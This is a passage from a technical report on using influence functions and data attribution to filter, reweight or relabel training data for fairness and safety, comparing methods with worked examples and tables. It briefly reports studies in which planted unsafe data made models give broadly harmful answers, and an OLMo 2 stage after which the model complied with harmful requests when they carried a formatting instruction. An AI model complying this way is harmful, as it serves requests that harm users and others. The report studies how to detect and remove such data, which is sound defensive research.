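The reported ranking scores for Ada3 also conflict. Its area under the precision-recall curve is 0.089, but any ranking with 50 of the 150 planted examples in its first 100 places would have an area above 0.10.

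The 2026 version of the work, retitled *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, introduces a method that reduces the noise from neutral tokens, such as stop words and harmless facts, in both the training examples and the target answers before comparing them. This made existing attribution methods better at filtering jailbreak examples (prompts and answers that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests) and at detecting gender bias. Better detection would leave fewer planted biographies in the training set, but Gemma and Llama responded so differently to similar removals that the gap after retraining is hard to predict from the number found.

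### Planted bias and bias in ordinary data

When researchers plant examples, they know which ones a method should find, but the search is also easier because the planted examples usually come from one source and push the model in the same direction. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that real unsafe data would be more varied.

A large gap can exist without any planted examples. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports a true-positive gap of about 14 points between men and women on the full Bias in Bios dataset. This figure covers all 28 occupations, so it isn't directly comparable with the physician-nurse gap. The imbalance runs through the whole dataset, so there is no set of 150 bad biographies to find.

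Even planted examples become harder to find when the ordinary data resembles them. In the *DATE-LM* benchmark, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Attribution methods performed substantially worse in a harder version, which added safe examples in a similar style, such as refusals of toxic requests. Across the benchmark's applications, simpler methods that don't use attribution, such as a language model trained to classify unsafe text, sometimes matched or beat attribution methods.

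Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested both planted and ordinary data. For the planted test, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture made a model give broadly harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 examples chosen by each method and retrained:

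| Selection method | Share of removals that were planted | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found far more planted examples than random selection did, but removing the examples it selected reduced harmful answers by less than two points more. The classifier found only slightly more planted examples than EK-FAC, yet removing its selections nearly eliminated the behaviour. Which planted examples remained, or what else each method removed, may therefore matter as much as how many planted examples it found.

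For the ordinary test, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 with LoRA on about 25,000 examples from its own fine-tuning data. They chose seven behaviours, including giving politically liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of them, removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples worked no better than removing examples at random, whichever method produced the scores. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. A version trained only on coding problems still gave liberal-leaning answers.

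Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3 had already learned most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only made it act more consistently as an assistant. They used a small sample of the fine-tuning data and did not measure gaps between groups. But if their explanation is right, it would also apply to gender bias. When a model learns to associate nursing with women in pre-training, deleting fine-tuning examples can't remove the source of that association.

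Some behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model can be traced to one stage of fine-tuning. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* examines OLMo 2, which refused certain harmful requests after its first stage of fine-tuning. The next stage trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it then complied with those requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Comparing the models saved after each stage shows that the change arose in the later one, so a search for its cause can start with that stage's data.

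### Suppressing tokens instead of removing documents

Coalson and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, from scratch on one billion tokens of ordinary web text that already contained some toxic passages. They scored each document by its influence on a varied set of toxic continuations, then removed the highest-scoring documents and trained again.

Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts text) by 21% and lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 13%.

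Coalson and colleagues then changed the method. They subtracted each example's influence on harmless continuations from its influence on toxic ones. Ladhak and colleagues used a similar contrast, but they compared an output with its own correction rather than two separate sets of texts. Coalson and colleagues also scored each token separately, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. They looked for documents with many high-scoring tokens and selected those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all tokens.

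The third change was to keep the documents but penalise the selected tokens during training. If Tᵢ is the set of selected positions in document i, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{tox}}(x_i) = -\sum_{j \notin T_i} \log P(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T_i} \log P(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j})$$

The first term trains the model as usual on the remaining tokens. The second has the opposite sign, so training makes the selected tokens less likely in that context. Coalson and colleagues set λ to 1.

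To measure toxicity, they had each model write 25 continuations of every prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score among them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average of these highest scores for Pythia-160M.

| Training | Average highest toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.557 | 25.8 |
| Replacing documents that contain banned words | 0.413 | 25.6 |
| Replacing documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 0.339 | 25.6 |
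| Token-level suppression | 0.101 | 26.8 |

The suppression method did much better than either filter, but it changed the scores, the unit of selection and the intervention together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better attribution and how much from penalising toxic text. The classifier filter reduced toxicity by 39%, more than removing half the documents by standard influence scores did, and it didn't raise perplexity. But the same classifier later measured the result, which favours this filter.

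Among models trained from scratch, suppression raised perplexity more in larger models. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0. Suppression worked better as a later fine-tuning stage, where it reduced the average highest toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9 and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%.

These experiments measure toxicity, not differences in how a model treats groups. A model can write less abuse about every group and still describe one group more negatively than another. It could also learn to avoid mentioning a group whose name often appears near the penalised tokens.

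### Debiasing by machine unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to approximate one trained without certain data. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to reduce bias. The method changes the sensitive attribute in an input, measures how much the model's prediction changes, and scores training examples by their influence on that difference. Its first version then edits the weights to remove the effect of the examples that most increase the difference, much as Fair-IJ does.

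A second version doesn't use the training data. It takes pairs of inputs from outside, a biased one cᵢ and a counterpart c̄ᵢ with the attribute changed, and updates the weights by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat{\theta} + \sum_i H^{-1}\big(\nabla \ell(c_i;\hat{\theta}) - \nabla \ell(\bar{c}_i;\hat{\theta})\big)$$

This raises the loss on the biased input and lowers it on the counterpart.

Chen and colleagues used the second version in their language-model test, so the test does not trace bias to training examples. The sentence pairs came from CrowS-Pairs, where one sentence in each pair is more stereotyped than the other. They changed only the last layer of BERT and GPT-2 and evaluated the models on StereoSet, a separate collection of stereotypes. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped option, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage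 in which it prefers a meaningful option to a meaningless one.

| Model | Attribute | Stereotype score before | After | Language score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gender | 60.3 | 57.8 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| BERT | Race | 57.0 | 57.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| BERT | Religion | 59.7 | 57.9 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| GPT-2 | Gender | 62.7 | 60.4 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-2 | Race | 58.9 | 60.4 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
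| GPT-2 | Religion | 63.3 | 58.4 | 91.0 | 86.1 |

The edit reduced gender and religious stereotyping but not racial stereotyping, and GPT-2's improvement on religion came with a drop of nearly five points in its language score. GPT-2's gender and race results after the edit are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

A simpler experiment compared the two versions on a classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits partly by their colour. Before editing, the classifier had 65.2% accuracy and a bias of 0.374. Editing it with the most harmful training examples took 37 seconds and gave 90.7% accuracy and a bias of 0.118. Editing it with outside pairs took less than a tenth of a second and gave 90.4% and 0.105. The bias in this experiment was simple and known in advance, and finding the responsible training examples brought almost no advantage.

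## Reweighting or relabelling examples

Deleting a training example sets its weight in the loss to zero, but a developer can also reduce the weight by less. For example, halving the weight of the correctly labelled comment that abuses a religion removes about half of its effect on the gap and still lets the classifier learn from it. This is most useful for small groups, which have few examples to spare.

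Influence estimates are also more accurate for smaller changes. In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the prediction for deleting the 10 was off by 0.5. If the 10 keeps half its weight, the prediction is 3.25 and the true weighted average is 3.14, an error of 0.11.

Another option is to keep an example's weight and change its content or label, for instance by correcting a wrong label. The main experiments on both approaches used tables of personal records or images, not text.

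### Group weights and individual weights

A simple form of reweighting gives the same weight to all examples that share a group and a label. The best-known version, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, uses

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

The numerator is the frequency the combination would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual frequency. Suppose a training set has the same make-up as the invented test set of 1,300 comments.

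| Comments | Number | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, about a religion | 100 | 0.69 |
| Harmless, about a religion | 200 | 1.15 |
| Toxic, other subjects | 200 | 1.15 |
| Harmless, other subjects | 800 | 0.96 |

With these weights, toxic comments make up 23.1% of each group, so a mention of religion by itself no longer helps to predict toxicity. But a slur wrongly labelled harmless gets the same extra weight as a peaceful remark about the religion. The method also requires a group label for every training example. In the simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, such weights could shift errors onto smaller groups.

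With individual weights, the slur and the peaceful remark can count differently in training. *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence* (Li and Liu, 2022) starts from the hypothesis that unfairness often comes from biased labels. If so, the ideal method would reduce the weight of mislabelled examples and leave the others unchanged. Li and Liu use influence scores to choose which examples to reweight.

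### The linear programme

Let wᵢ be the fraction of example i's weight that the method removes, so 0 leaves the example unchanged and 1 deletes it. Each example has two scores: its fairness influence I_G, and its influence I_L on the validation loss, which is positive if the example raises that loss. Li and Liu use the opposite signs. In the notation used here, their method solves

$$\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i\, I_G(z_i) = G(\hat{\theta}), \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i\, I_L(z_i) \ge 0, \quad 0 \le w_i \le 1$$

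The first constraint is that the gap must be predicted to close completely. The second is that validation loss must be predicted not to rise. The method removes the least weight that satisfies both. This is a linear programme, meaning the unknowns appear only in weighted sums, and standard software can solve it exactly.

Suppose the gap is 5 points and three of the training examples are candidates for less weight. The numbers are invented.

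| Example | Predicted fall in the gap if deleted | Predicted fall in the loss if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 points | −0.02 |
| B | 2 points | 0.01 |
| C | −1 point | 0.03 |

Deleting A narrows the gap most but raises the loss. Deleting B improves both, and deleting C lowers the loss but widens the gap. With the loss measured in hundredths, the constraints are

$$4w_A + 2w_B - w_C = 5, \qquad -2w_A + w_B + 3w_C \ge 0$$

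The first gives w_A = (5 − 2w_B + w_C)/4. Substituting this into the total and into the second constraint leaves a problem with two unknowns:

$$\min\; 1.25 + 0.5\,w_B + 1.25\,w_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2w_B + 2.5\,w_C \ge 2.5$$

Raising the left side of the constraint by one unit adds 0.25 to the total weight removed if the increase comes from w_B and 0.5 if it comes from w_C. The best choice is therefore to set w_B to its maximum of 1 and get the remaining 0.5 from w_C = 0.2, which makes w_A = 0.8. The method deletes B and keeps a fifth of A's weight and four fifths of C's. Reducing C's weight widens the gap slightly, but it also lowers the loss, which makes up for the reduction in A. The total weight removed is 2. If the developer could only delete whole examples, they would have to remove all three to meet both constraints.

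Few examples in a large dataset need fractional weights like those in this solution. A linear programme with two constraints besides the limits on each unknown always has a best solution in which at most two unknowns lie strictly between their limits. In a dataset of 100,000 comments, the method can therefore keep or delete all but two. In practice, it is mostly a way to choose which examples to delete while keeping track of the loss, rather than a way to reduce the weights of many examples slightly.

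Li and Liu also prove that some choice of w lowers the predicted gap without raising the predicted loss. They assume that the gradients of the training examples span every direction in which the model can move, which requires at least as many examples as trained weights. A logistic regression with about 100 inputs and 22,622 training records can easily meet this condition, but the LoRA-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, with 129.9 million trained weights, could not meet it on a dataset of Jigsaw's size. The theorem guarantees only some improvement in the linear estimate, which may be far too little to close the gap.

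Because the estimates get worse as the method removes more weight, Li and Liu added two settings and tuned them on the validation set. One sets how much of the predicted gap to close, and the other sets a minimum fall in the predicted loss. For equal opportunity on the Adult census data, they aimed to close half of the predicted gap. If the constraints have no solution, the method minimizes the predicted gap while removing a limited share of the data, between 2% and 10% in the reported results.

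### Does equal opportunity come at no cost?

Equal opportunity means that both groups have the same true-positive rate. Li and Liu tested their method on four tabular datasets: Adult (45,222 people, by gender), COMPAS (6,167 defendants, by race), German Credit (1,000 people, by age) and Communities and Crime (1,994 communities, by the share of Black residents). They used logistic regression on all four and also a two-layer neural network on Adult and COMPAS. For the network, they calculated influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. In most of their plots, the gap between groups shrinks while test accuracy stays the same or rises slightly. In a few, accuracy falls slightly. Closing a demographic parity gap must sometimes lower accuracy, because even a perfect classifier can have one.

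Other researchers have since used the method as a baseline, with mixed results. In *IFFair*, a version aimed at the false-positive gap changed the accuracy of logistic regression by at most 0.3 points on the same four datasets. With a small neural network on Adult, it cut the false-positive gap from 11.3 points to 2.1 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is close to what Li and Liu claim.

*FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2024) reports worse results for the same method. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point on Adult, 3.5 on German Credit and 0.8 on COMPAS, and the gap in true-positive rates on German Credit grew from 4.1 points to 10.7. One weakness of this comparison is that the unweighted model was 69.8% accurate on Adult, where predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.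 The method can therefore achieve equal opportunity without losing accuracy on some tabular datasets, but it does not guarantee this.

### FairIF

FairIF also starts with a fully trained model and a validation set with group labels. It then finds an extra weight εᵢ for each training example, positive or negative, by minimising

$$\Big(D_{\text{TPR}} + \sum_i \epsilon_i\, I_{\text{TPR}}(z_i)\Big)^2 + \Big(D_{\text{TNR}} + \sum_i \epsilon_i\, I_{\text{TNR}}(z_i)\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \epsilon \rVert_2$$

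D_TPR is a smooth version of the signed difference between the groups' true-positive rates, and I_TPR(zᵢ) is the example's influence on that difference. The second term does the same for the true-negative rate, the share of negative examples that the model gets right. Both squares are zero when the predicted rates are equal across the groups. The last term penalises large changes. The developer then retrains the model with the new weights.

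FairIF spreads small changes over many examples. At the minimum of its objective, each example's extra weight is a fixed combination of its two scores, so doubling both scores doubles the change. FairIF has no constraint to protect accuracy and relies instead on the changes being small.

Wang and colleagues' method needs group labels only on the validation data, which they present as an advantage over earlier methods. It does have this advantage over group weights, but Li and Liu's linear programme also needs no group labels on the training data.

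The experiments used logistic regression for three tabular datasets, and ResNet-18, an image model, for two collections of face photographs, FairFace and CelebA. In FairFace the model predicted gender, and the groups were Black and White people. In CelebA it recognised blond hair, and the groups were women and men. The table gives each gap in points. Its equalised odds gaps are twice the averages in the paper, to match the definition in this report.

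| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | True-positive gap before | After | Equalised odds gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 69.8% | 69.0% | 30 | 27 | 60 | 34 |
| German Credit | 75.5% | 74.7% | 4 | 2 | 17 | 3 |
| COMPAS | 68.1% | 67.5% | 22 | 22 | 37 | 31 |
| FairFace | 86.7% | 86.6% | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| CelebA | 95.4% | 95.4% | 50 | 31 | 50 | 24 |

Accuracy barely changed on the image data and fell by less than one point on the tabular data. The fairness gains varied more, and on COMPAS the true-positive gap hardly changed. In the final CelebA figures, the equalised odds gap is smaller than the true-positive gap. These figures can't both be right, because the equalised odds gap includes the true-positive gap.

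On CelebA, FairIF raised weights most for men with blond or white hair, who are rare in the data, and lowered them most for blond women. Choosing weights by group would change them in the same directions. Individual weights may still have helped, since FairSMOTE, which balances the classes across groups, left a true-positive gap of 39 points.

The experiment closest to fine-tuning a language model started from ResNets pre-trained on a general image collection. FairIF reduced the equalised odds gap by 26% to 78% across three model sizes and both face datasets, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.4%.

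FairIF's results depend on the size of the validation set. With only a tenth of the usual validation data, the true-positive gap on CelebA was 48 points, almost the same as without FairIF, and accuracy was 2.2 points lower.

Wang and colleagues also argue that equal true-positive and true-negative rates lead to equal accuracy. Their proof covers only special cases, such as groups with the same share of positive examples, and toxicity data rarely fit these cases. In the *WILDS* test set, 31.5% of comments mentioning Black identity are toxic, compared with 9.4% of those mentioning Christian identity. A classifier that caught 70% of toxic comments and cleared 90% of harmless ones in both groups would be 83.7% accurate for the first group and 88.1% for the second.

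### IFFair

IFFair, from December 2025, estimates how much each example raises the total loss of the disadvantaged group and how much it raises that of the other group. An example that raises the disadvantaged group's loss more is a candidate for less weight.

The method has two versions. IFFair-Uniform selects only examples that hurt the disadvantaged group and help the other group, and gives them all the same reduced weight. IFFair-Diverse includes every example that hurts the disadvantaged group more than the other, and solves a linear programme much like Li and Liu's. This programme also has two constraints, so it too can either fully keep or fully delete each example, with few exceptions.

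The score in *IFFair* adds up the loss within each group instead of averaging it, which is a problem for small groups. If 4% of comments mention a religion, a training example could raise the loss on each of them by ten times as much as on any other comment and still raise their total loss by less than that of the other comments. The method would then leave that example unchanged. The method also needs a group label for every training example.

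The experiments covered 28 combinations of seven tabular datasets and four fairness measures. With logistic regression, the uniform version improved fairness by more than half in 17 combinations, and the diverse version did so in 19. The diverse version's accuracy rose on four datasets, stayed the same on one and fell by about one point on two.

AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, fell on at least five of the seven datasets, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. On LSAC, a dataset about law students, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 77.8% while AUC fell from 86.6% to 82.5%. The model became worse at ranking people, and the higher accuracy probably came from a shift in how often it predicted each class.

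*IFFair* also tested group weights that give each combination of group and label the same total weight. With a neural network on Adult, group weights cut the equalised odds gap from 0.202 to 0.109, and IFFair-Diverse cut it to 0.142. However, group weights lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 80.3%, compared with 84.1% for IFFair. Results on COMPAS and Communities and Crime showed the same trade-off. On German Credit, group weights increased the gap from 0.196 to 0.428, while IFFair reduced it to 0.052.

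### Shapley-value weighting

An influence score describes a change to one example while all the others stay in place. A Shapley value averages the example's contribution over every possible subset S of the other training data:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here D is the training set and v(S) is the quantity of interest for a model trained on S, such as a group's true-positive rate. Identical examples get the same value, and the values of all examples add up to v(D). Near-duplicates therefore share the credit, as they do with TracIn.

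Calculating this directly would require training on every subset. FairShap, the method in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, avoids this by using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example by looking at the k most similar training examples. For each reference example, FairShap sorts the training data from nearest to farthest and works backwards from the last:

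$$\Phi_n = \frac{m_n}{n}, \qquad \Phi_i = \Phi_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{\max(k,i)}$$

The number mᵢ is 1 if training example i has the same label as the reference example and 0 if not. Suppose the reference comment is toxic, k is 1, and the training set has three comments, which are toxic, harmless and toxic from nearest to farthest. Their values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. These add up to 1 because the classifier labels the reference comment correctly when it uses the full training set.

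Averaging the values over the positive reference examples in each group shows how much a training example contributes to that group's true-positive rate. FairShap gives more weight to examples that help the disadvantaged group more than the other group. The weights are calculated for a nearest-neighbour classifier, so they may suit the model that the developer trains less well. However, they are quick to calculate, taking 48 seconds on a laptop processor for 100,000 records with 18 features.

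The table gives the true-positive gap in points, with accuracy in brackets, averaged over 50 random splits of each dataset. The classifier used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

| Data and attribute | No weights | One weight per group and label | Li and Liu | FairShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 45.1 (80.3%) | 0.2 (79.0%) | 15.9 (78.7%) | 0.2 (79.0%) |
| Adult, race | 16.4 (80.3%) | 1.0 (80.3%) | 4.2 (79.7%) | 0.9 (80.2%) |
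| COMPAS, sex | 15.8 (66.6%) | 2.0 (66.4%) | 12.9 (66.3%) | 1.3 (66.1%) |
| COMPAS, race | 18.4 (66.3%) | 2.8 (64.9%) | 16.5 (66.0%) | 2.7 (65.0%) |
| German Credit, sex | 10.7 (69.7%) | 6.2 (69.5%) | 10.7 (69.7%) | 2.9 (68.3%) |
| German Credit, age | 22.4 (70.4%) | 4.0 (68.4%) | 22.4 (70.4%) | 2.4 (68.5%) |

On Adult and COMPAS, giving each of four groups a single weight did about as well as weighting thousands of examples individually. FairShap had an advantage on German Credit, but its models there were poor. When it equalised treatment by age, the macro-F1 score, which counts both classes equally, fell from 0.52 to 0.37, below the score of about 0.41 that a model would get by rating everyone a good credit risk.

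Li and Liu's method did much worse in this comparison than in their own experiments, and on German Credit it changed nothing. The comparison used their published settings without retuning them. Influence functions also don't apply to decision trees, so the weights must have come from a different model.

FairShap trained a network to recognise gender in photographs. The training data came from a biased collection, and the reference examples came from FairFace, which is balanced by gender and race. The share of women that the network recognised rose from 63.5% to 78.2%, the share of men fell from 89.6% to 81.3%, and accuracy rose from 77.2% to 79.9%. The network compared photographs using vectors from a pre-trained model, and text embeddings could do the same for comments.

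### Changing labels, groups and features

Yao and Liu estimate what would happen if a training example were different. Replacing an example zᵢ with a changed version ẑᵢ amounts to deleting one and adding the other, so the score is the difference between their fairness influences:

$$I_G(z_i \to \hat{z}_i) = I_G(z_i) - I_G(\hat{z}_i)$$

A positive score means that the replacement should narrow the gap.

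The score for changing a comment's label depends only on c, the factor in the two-factor formula that measures how an upward push on the comment's toxicity score changes the gap. Switching the label from toxic to harmless has a score of c, and switching it from harmless to toxic has a score of −c. The table applies this to the four invented comments from earlier.

| Training comment | Label | Score for deleting it | Score for switching its label |
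|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse that names the religion | Toxic (right) | +0.2 | +1 |
| "I belong to this religion" | Toxic (wrong) | +0.7 | +1 |
| A remark about the weather | Harmless (right) | +0.05 | +0.5 |
| A slur against followers of the religion | Harmless (wrong) | −0.9 | −1 |

A developer who switched the labels with the highest scores would correct the second comment but also mark real abuse as harmless. The developer would switch the weather remark's label next and leave the slur with its wrong label. The scores rank labels by their effect on the gap and do not indicate which are correct, so for relabelling they are useful mainly for choosing which comments people should check.

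Yao and Liu tested the scores on the Adult dataset after flipping labels at rates that differed by gender. The highest-scoring examples contained many more flipped labels than a random sample, and correcting them narrowed the gap. The task was easier than it would be with ordinary data, because wrong labels had caused the extra unfairness.

Changing the group is harder, because other details usually change with it. Yao and Liu train a generator that takes the features of someone in one group and produces features typical of the other. A second network is trained to distinguish the results from real examples, and a penalty keeps each result close to its original. They change a feature, such as whether a face looks young or old, in the same way. The original model then labels the new example, so if that model is biased, the new label may be too.

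They tried these replacements on 1,000 synthetic examples and on COMPAS, Adult and CelebA, retraining ten times for each setting. Changing the group helped in most cases, especially for demographic parity. When they greatly increased the number of high-earning men in Adult, almost all the highest-scoring examples were men, reflecting an imbalance that a simple count would also have shown. Replacing them with generated examples of women narrowed the gap.

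### Choosing between adding, removing and relabelling

The best change also depends on what a developer may do with the data. Richardson, Sattigeri and colleagues (2023), in *Add-Remove-or-Relabel*, describe four kinds of practitioner:

- **Free-range practitioners** have the model, its training data and new data, and few rules restrict them.
- **Protocol practitioners** have the same access, but rules may forbid them to delete or relabel data, or even to use sensitive attributes. They are most likely to collect better data.
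- **Data-limited practitioners** can change the training set but can't get new examples, so they may be reluctant to delete any.
- **Auditing practitioners** can only run their own data through the model and look at the results.

The method trains a model, measures its gap and scores each training example. It then finds the point where the curve of sorted scores bends sharply, and treats the examples beyond it as significant. The developer adds, removes or relabels examples, once or in repeated rounds with retraining, up to a maximum number of changes that the developer sets. Each strategy makes only one type of change so that people can follow what happened.

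Richardson and colleagues consider the scores from *Repairing without Retraining* for use by auditors, who can compute them without access to the model's weights or training data. The scores describe a change in the evaluation population, not in the model, so experiments are needed to determine whether they can substitute for fairness influence.

Dixon and colleagues reduced unfairness in a text model without using attribution. They added Wikipedia passages to the training data, choosing them by counting identity words. Fairness influence could refine that choice, because the formula can also score comments that are not yet in the training set.

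### Applying these methods to text

A text classifier's loss is also an average over examples, so the same weighting method can be used unchanged. The closest match to the tabular experiments is a logistic regression on fixed text representations, which Chhabra and colleagues used when they used influence to choose which Jigsaw texts to delete. The linear programme mostly deletes examples, so their result gives some indirect support for using it on text.

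Reweighting may have little effect in full fine-tuning, because a model large enough to fit every training comment can bring the loss close to zero whatever positive weights the comments have. Deleting a comment can still have an effect, because the model no longer has to fit it. Stopping training after a few passes through the data reduces the problem, and FairIF's results with pre-trained ResNets show that weights can still matter in large networks.

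Missing group labels limit the choice of method. FairIF, FairShap, and Li and Liu's method could be used to train on the CivilComments texts that have no identity annotations, but IFFair and group weights could not.

Changing an example's group is easier in text than in a table. A developer can replace "Muslim" with "Christian" and read the result, although the new comment may be false or make no sense. A language model could make larger edits, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* applies that idea to the answers in fine-tuning data. Relabelling is harder in text, because a comment that half of the raters found toxic has no correct label to restore, whereas records can confirm whether someone earns more than $50,000.

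## Whether retraining does what the scores predict

Deleting, reweighting and relabelling examples all rely on influence scores to predict the effect of the change, and the only direct way to check those predictions is to change the data and retrain. This tests two of the four premises: that the scores identify the right examples, and that retraining without them has the predicted effect. The predictions are accurate for logistic regression but much less accurate for deep networks.

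### Why a forecast can fail

A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a convex, bowl-shaped loss, so training ends at the same lowest point wherever it starts. Removing one example moves that point slightly, and the influence function estimates the move well.

The loss of a fine-tuned network has many low points. Retraining can end near a different one, depending on the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new layer. Training also usually stops before it reaches a low point, so the weights would keep changing if training continued, even on the same data.

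Variation between random seeds can hide the effect of deleting training examples. In the earlier worked example, removing 20 comments should cut the gap by 1.4 points. If the gap's standard deviation across seeds is 2 points, a developer would need about 17 training runs with the comments and 17 without them for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared predicted effects with the results of retraining on image and tabular data. They started with networks small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

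The correlation also fell as networks got deeper. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights, 0.51 for one with 44,000 and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. Weight decay did not reliably raise the correlation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

Accuracy also depended on which prediction the researchers tried to explain. With one small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The correlation was high only for the training examples with the largest scores and dropped sharply for those with middling scores. This matters less for methods that delete a few top-ranked examples than for FairIF, which reweights every example by its score.

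Basu and colleagues tried two test images on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, and the correlation was below 0.15 for both. But the retraining results were unreliable. Two more passes through the data, with no image removed, changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily outweigh the effect of removing a single image.

### What the scores estimate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement to its sources. They began with ordinary retraining and changed it step by step until it matched what the formula calculates:

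1. Start from the finished weights instead of the original starting point.
2. Add a penalty for moving away from those weights, which is the effect of damping.
3. Stop fitting the training labels, and penalise changes in the model's predictions instead. The finished weights then count as a minimum even if training stopped early.
4. Replace the network with a straight-line approximation.
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately.

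The first three steps caused most of the disagreement in the neural networks tested. For logistic regression, all five steps made little difference. In a small language model trained for ten passes, the third step, which corrects for early stopping, made the largest difference.

Bae and colleagues named the result of the first three steps the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For the deletion of example zᵢ, it is

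$$\theta^{\text{PBRF}}_{-i} = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j(\theta,\hat{\theta}) - \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z_i;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat{\theta}\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term measures how much the predictions on the training data have changed. For the usual loss, minimizing this term is equivalent to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. The second term raises the loss on the deleted example, and the third keeps the weights close to their current values.

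They then deleted randomly chosen MNIST images one at a time and compared the influence estimates with three kinds of result. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
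| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With about 20 deletions per network, a correlation can differ from zero by 0.2 or more through chance, so the estimates had no detectable relation to retraining from the start. The retrained networks began from the same initial weights as the originals, so a shared starting point, which fine-tuned models also have, is not enough to make the estimates accurate.

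Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, and that they are still useful for finding mislabelled examples. This defence is weaker for fairness, because a developer who deletes comments and retrains will deploy the retrained model, so that model's fairness gap is the one that affects people. Fair-IJ is a partial exception because it edits the finished weights directly, which is closer to what the PBRF describes.

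Later researchers have largely accepted this account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, introduces the PBRF as a remedy for the original formula's poor performance in practice. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of examples, uses the PBRF instead of retraining as its reference. A method can match the PBRF closely and still mispredict what a retrained model will do.

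Tests at larger scale have often compared one way of calculating the scores with another, which does not measure how well the scores predict retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) covers models with up to 52 billion weights and compares its estimates with those of slower iterative methods. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison on a language model with about 1.6 million weights. EK-FAC had a rank correlation of 0.61 with a slow iterative solution, compared with 0.22 for gradient dot products and 0.01 for TRAK. TRAK approximates a different quantity, so its low correlation is not necessarily a failure.

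### Deleting many examples at once

Fairness methods often delete hundreds or thousands of examples. Adding up their scores assumes that each deletion has the same effect whatever else the developer has deleted.

Suppose a religion's name appears in 25 training comments, 20 toxic and 5 harmless. A simple classifier that has one weight for the name and no other information about these comments will learn to give each of them an 80% probability of being toxic. According to the influence function, deleting one of the toxic comments should lower this probability by 0.8 percentage points.

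| Toxic comments deleted | Predicted probability | Probability after retraining |
|---|---|---|
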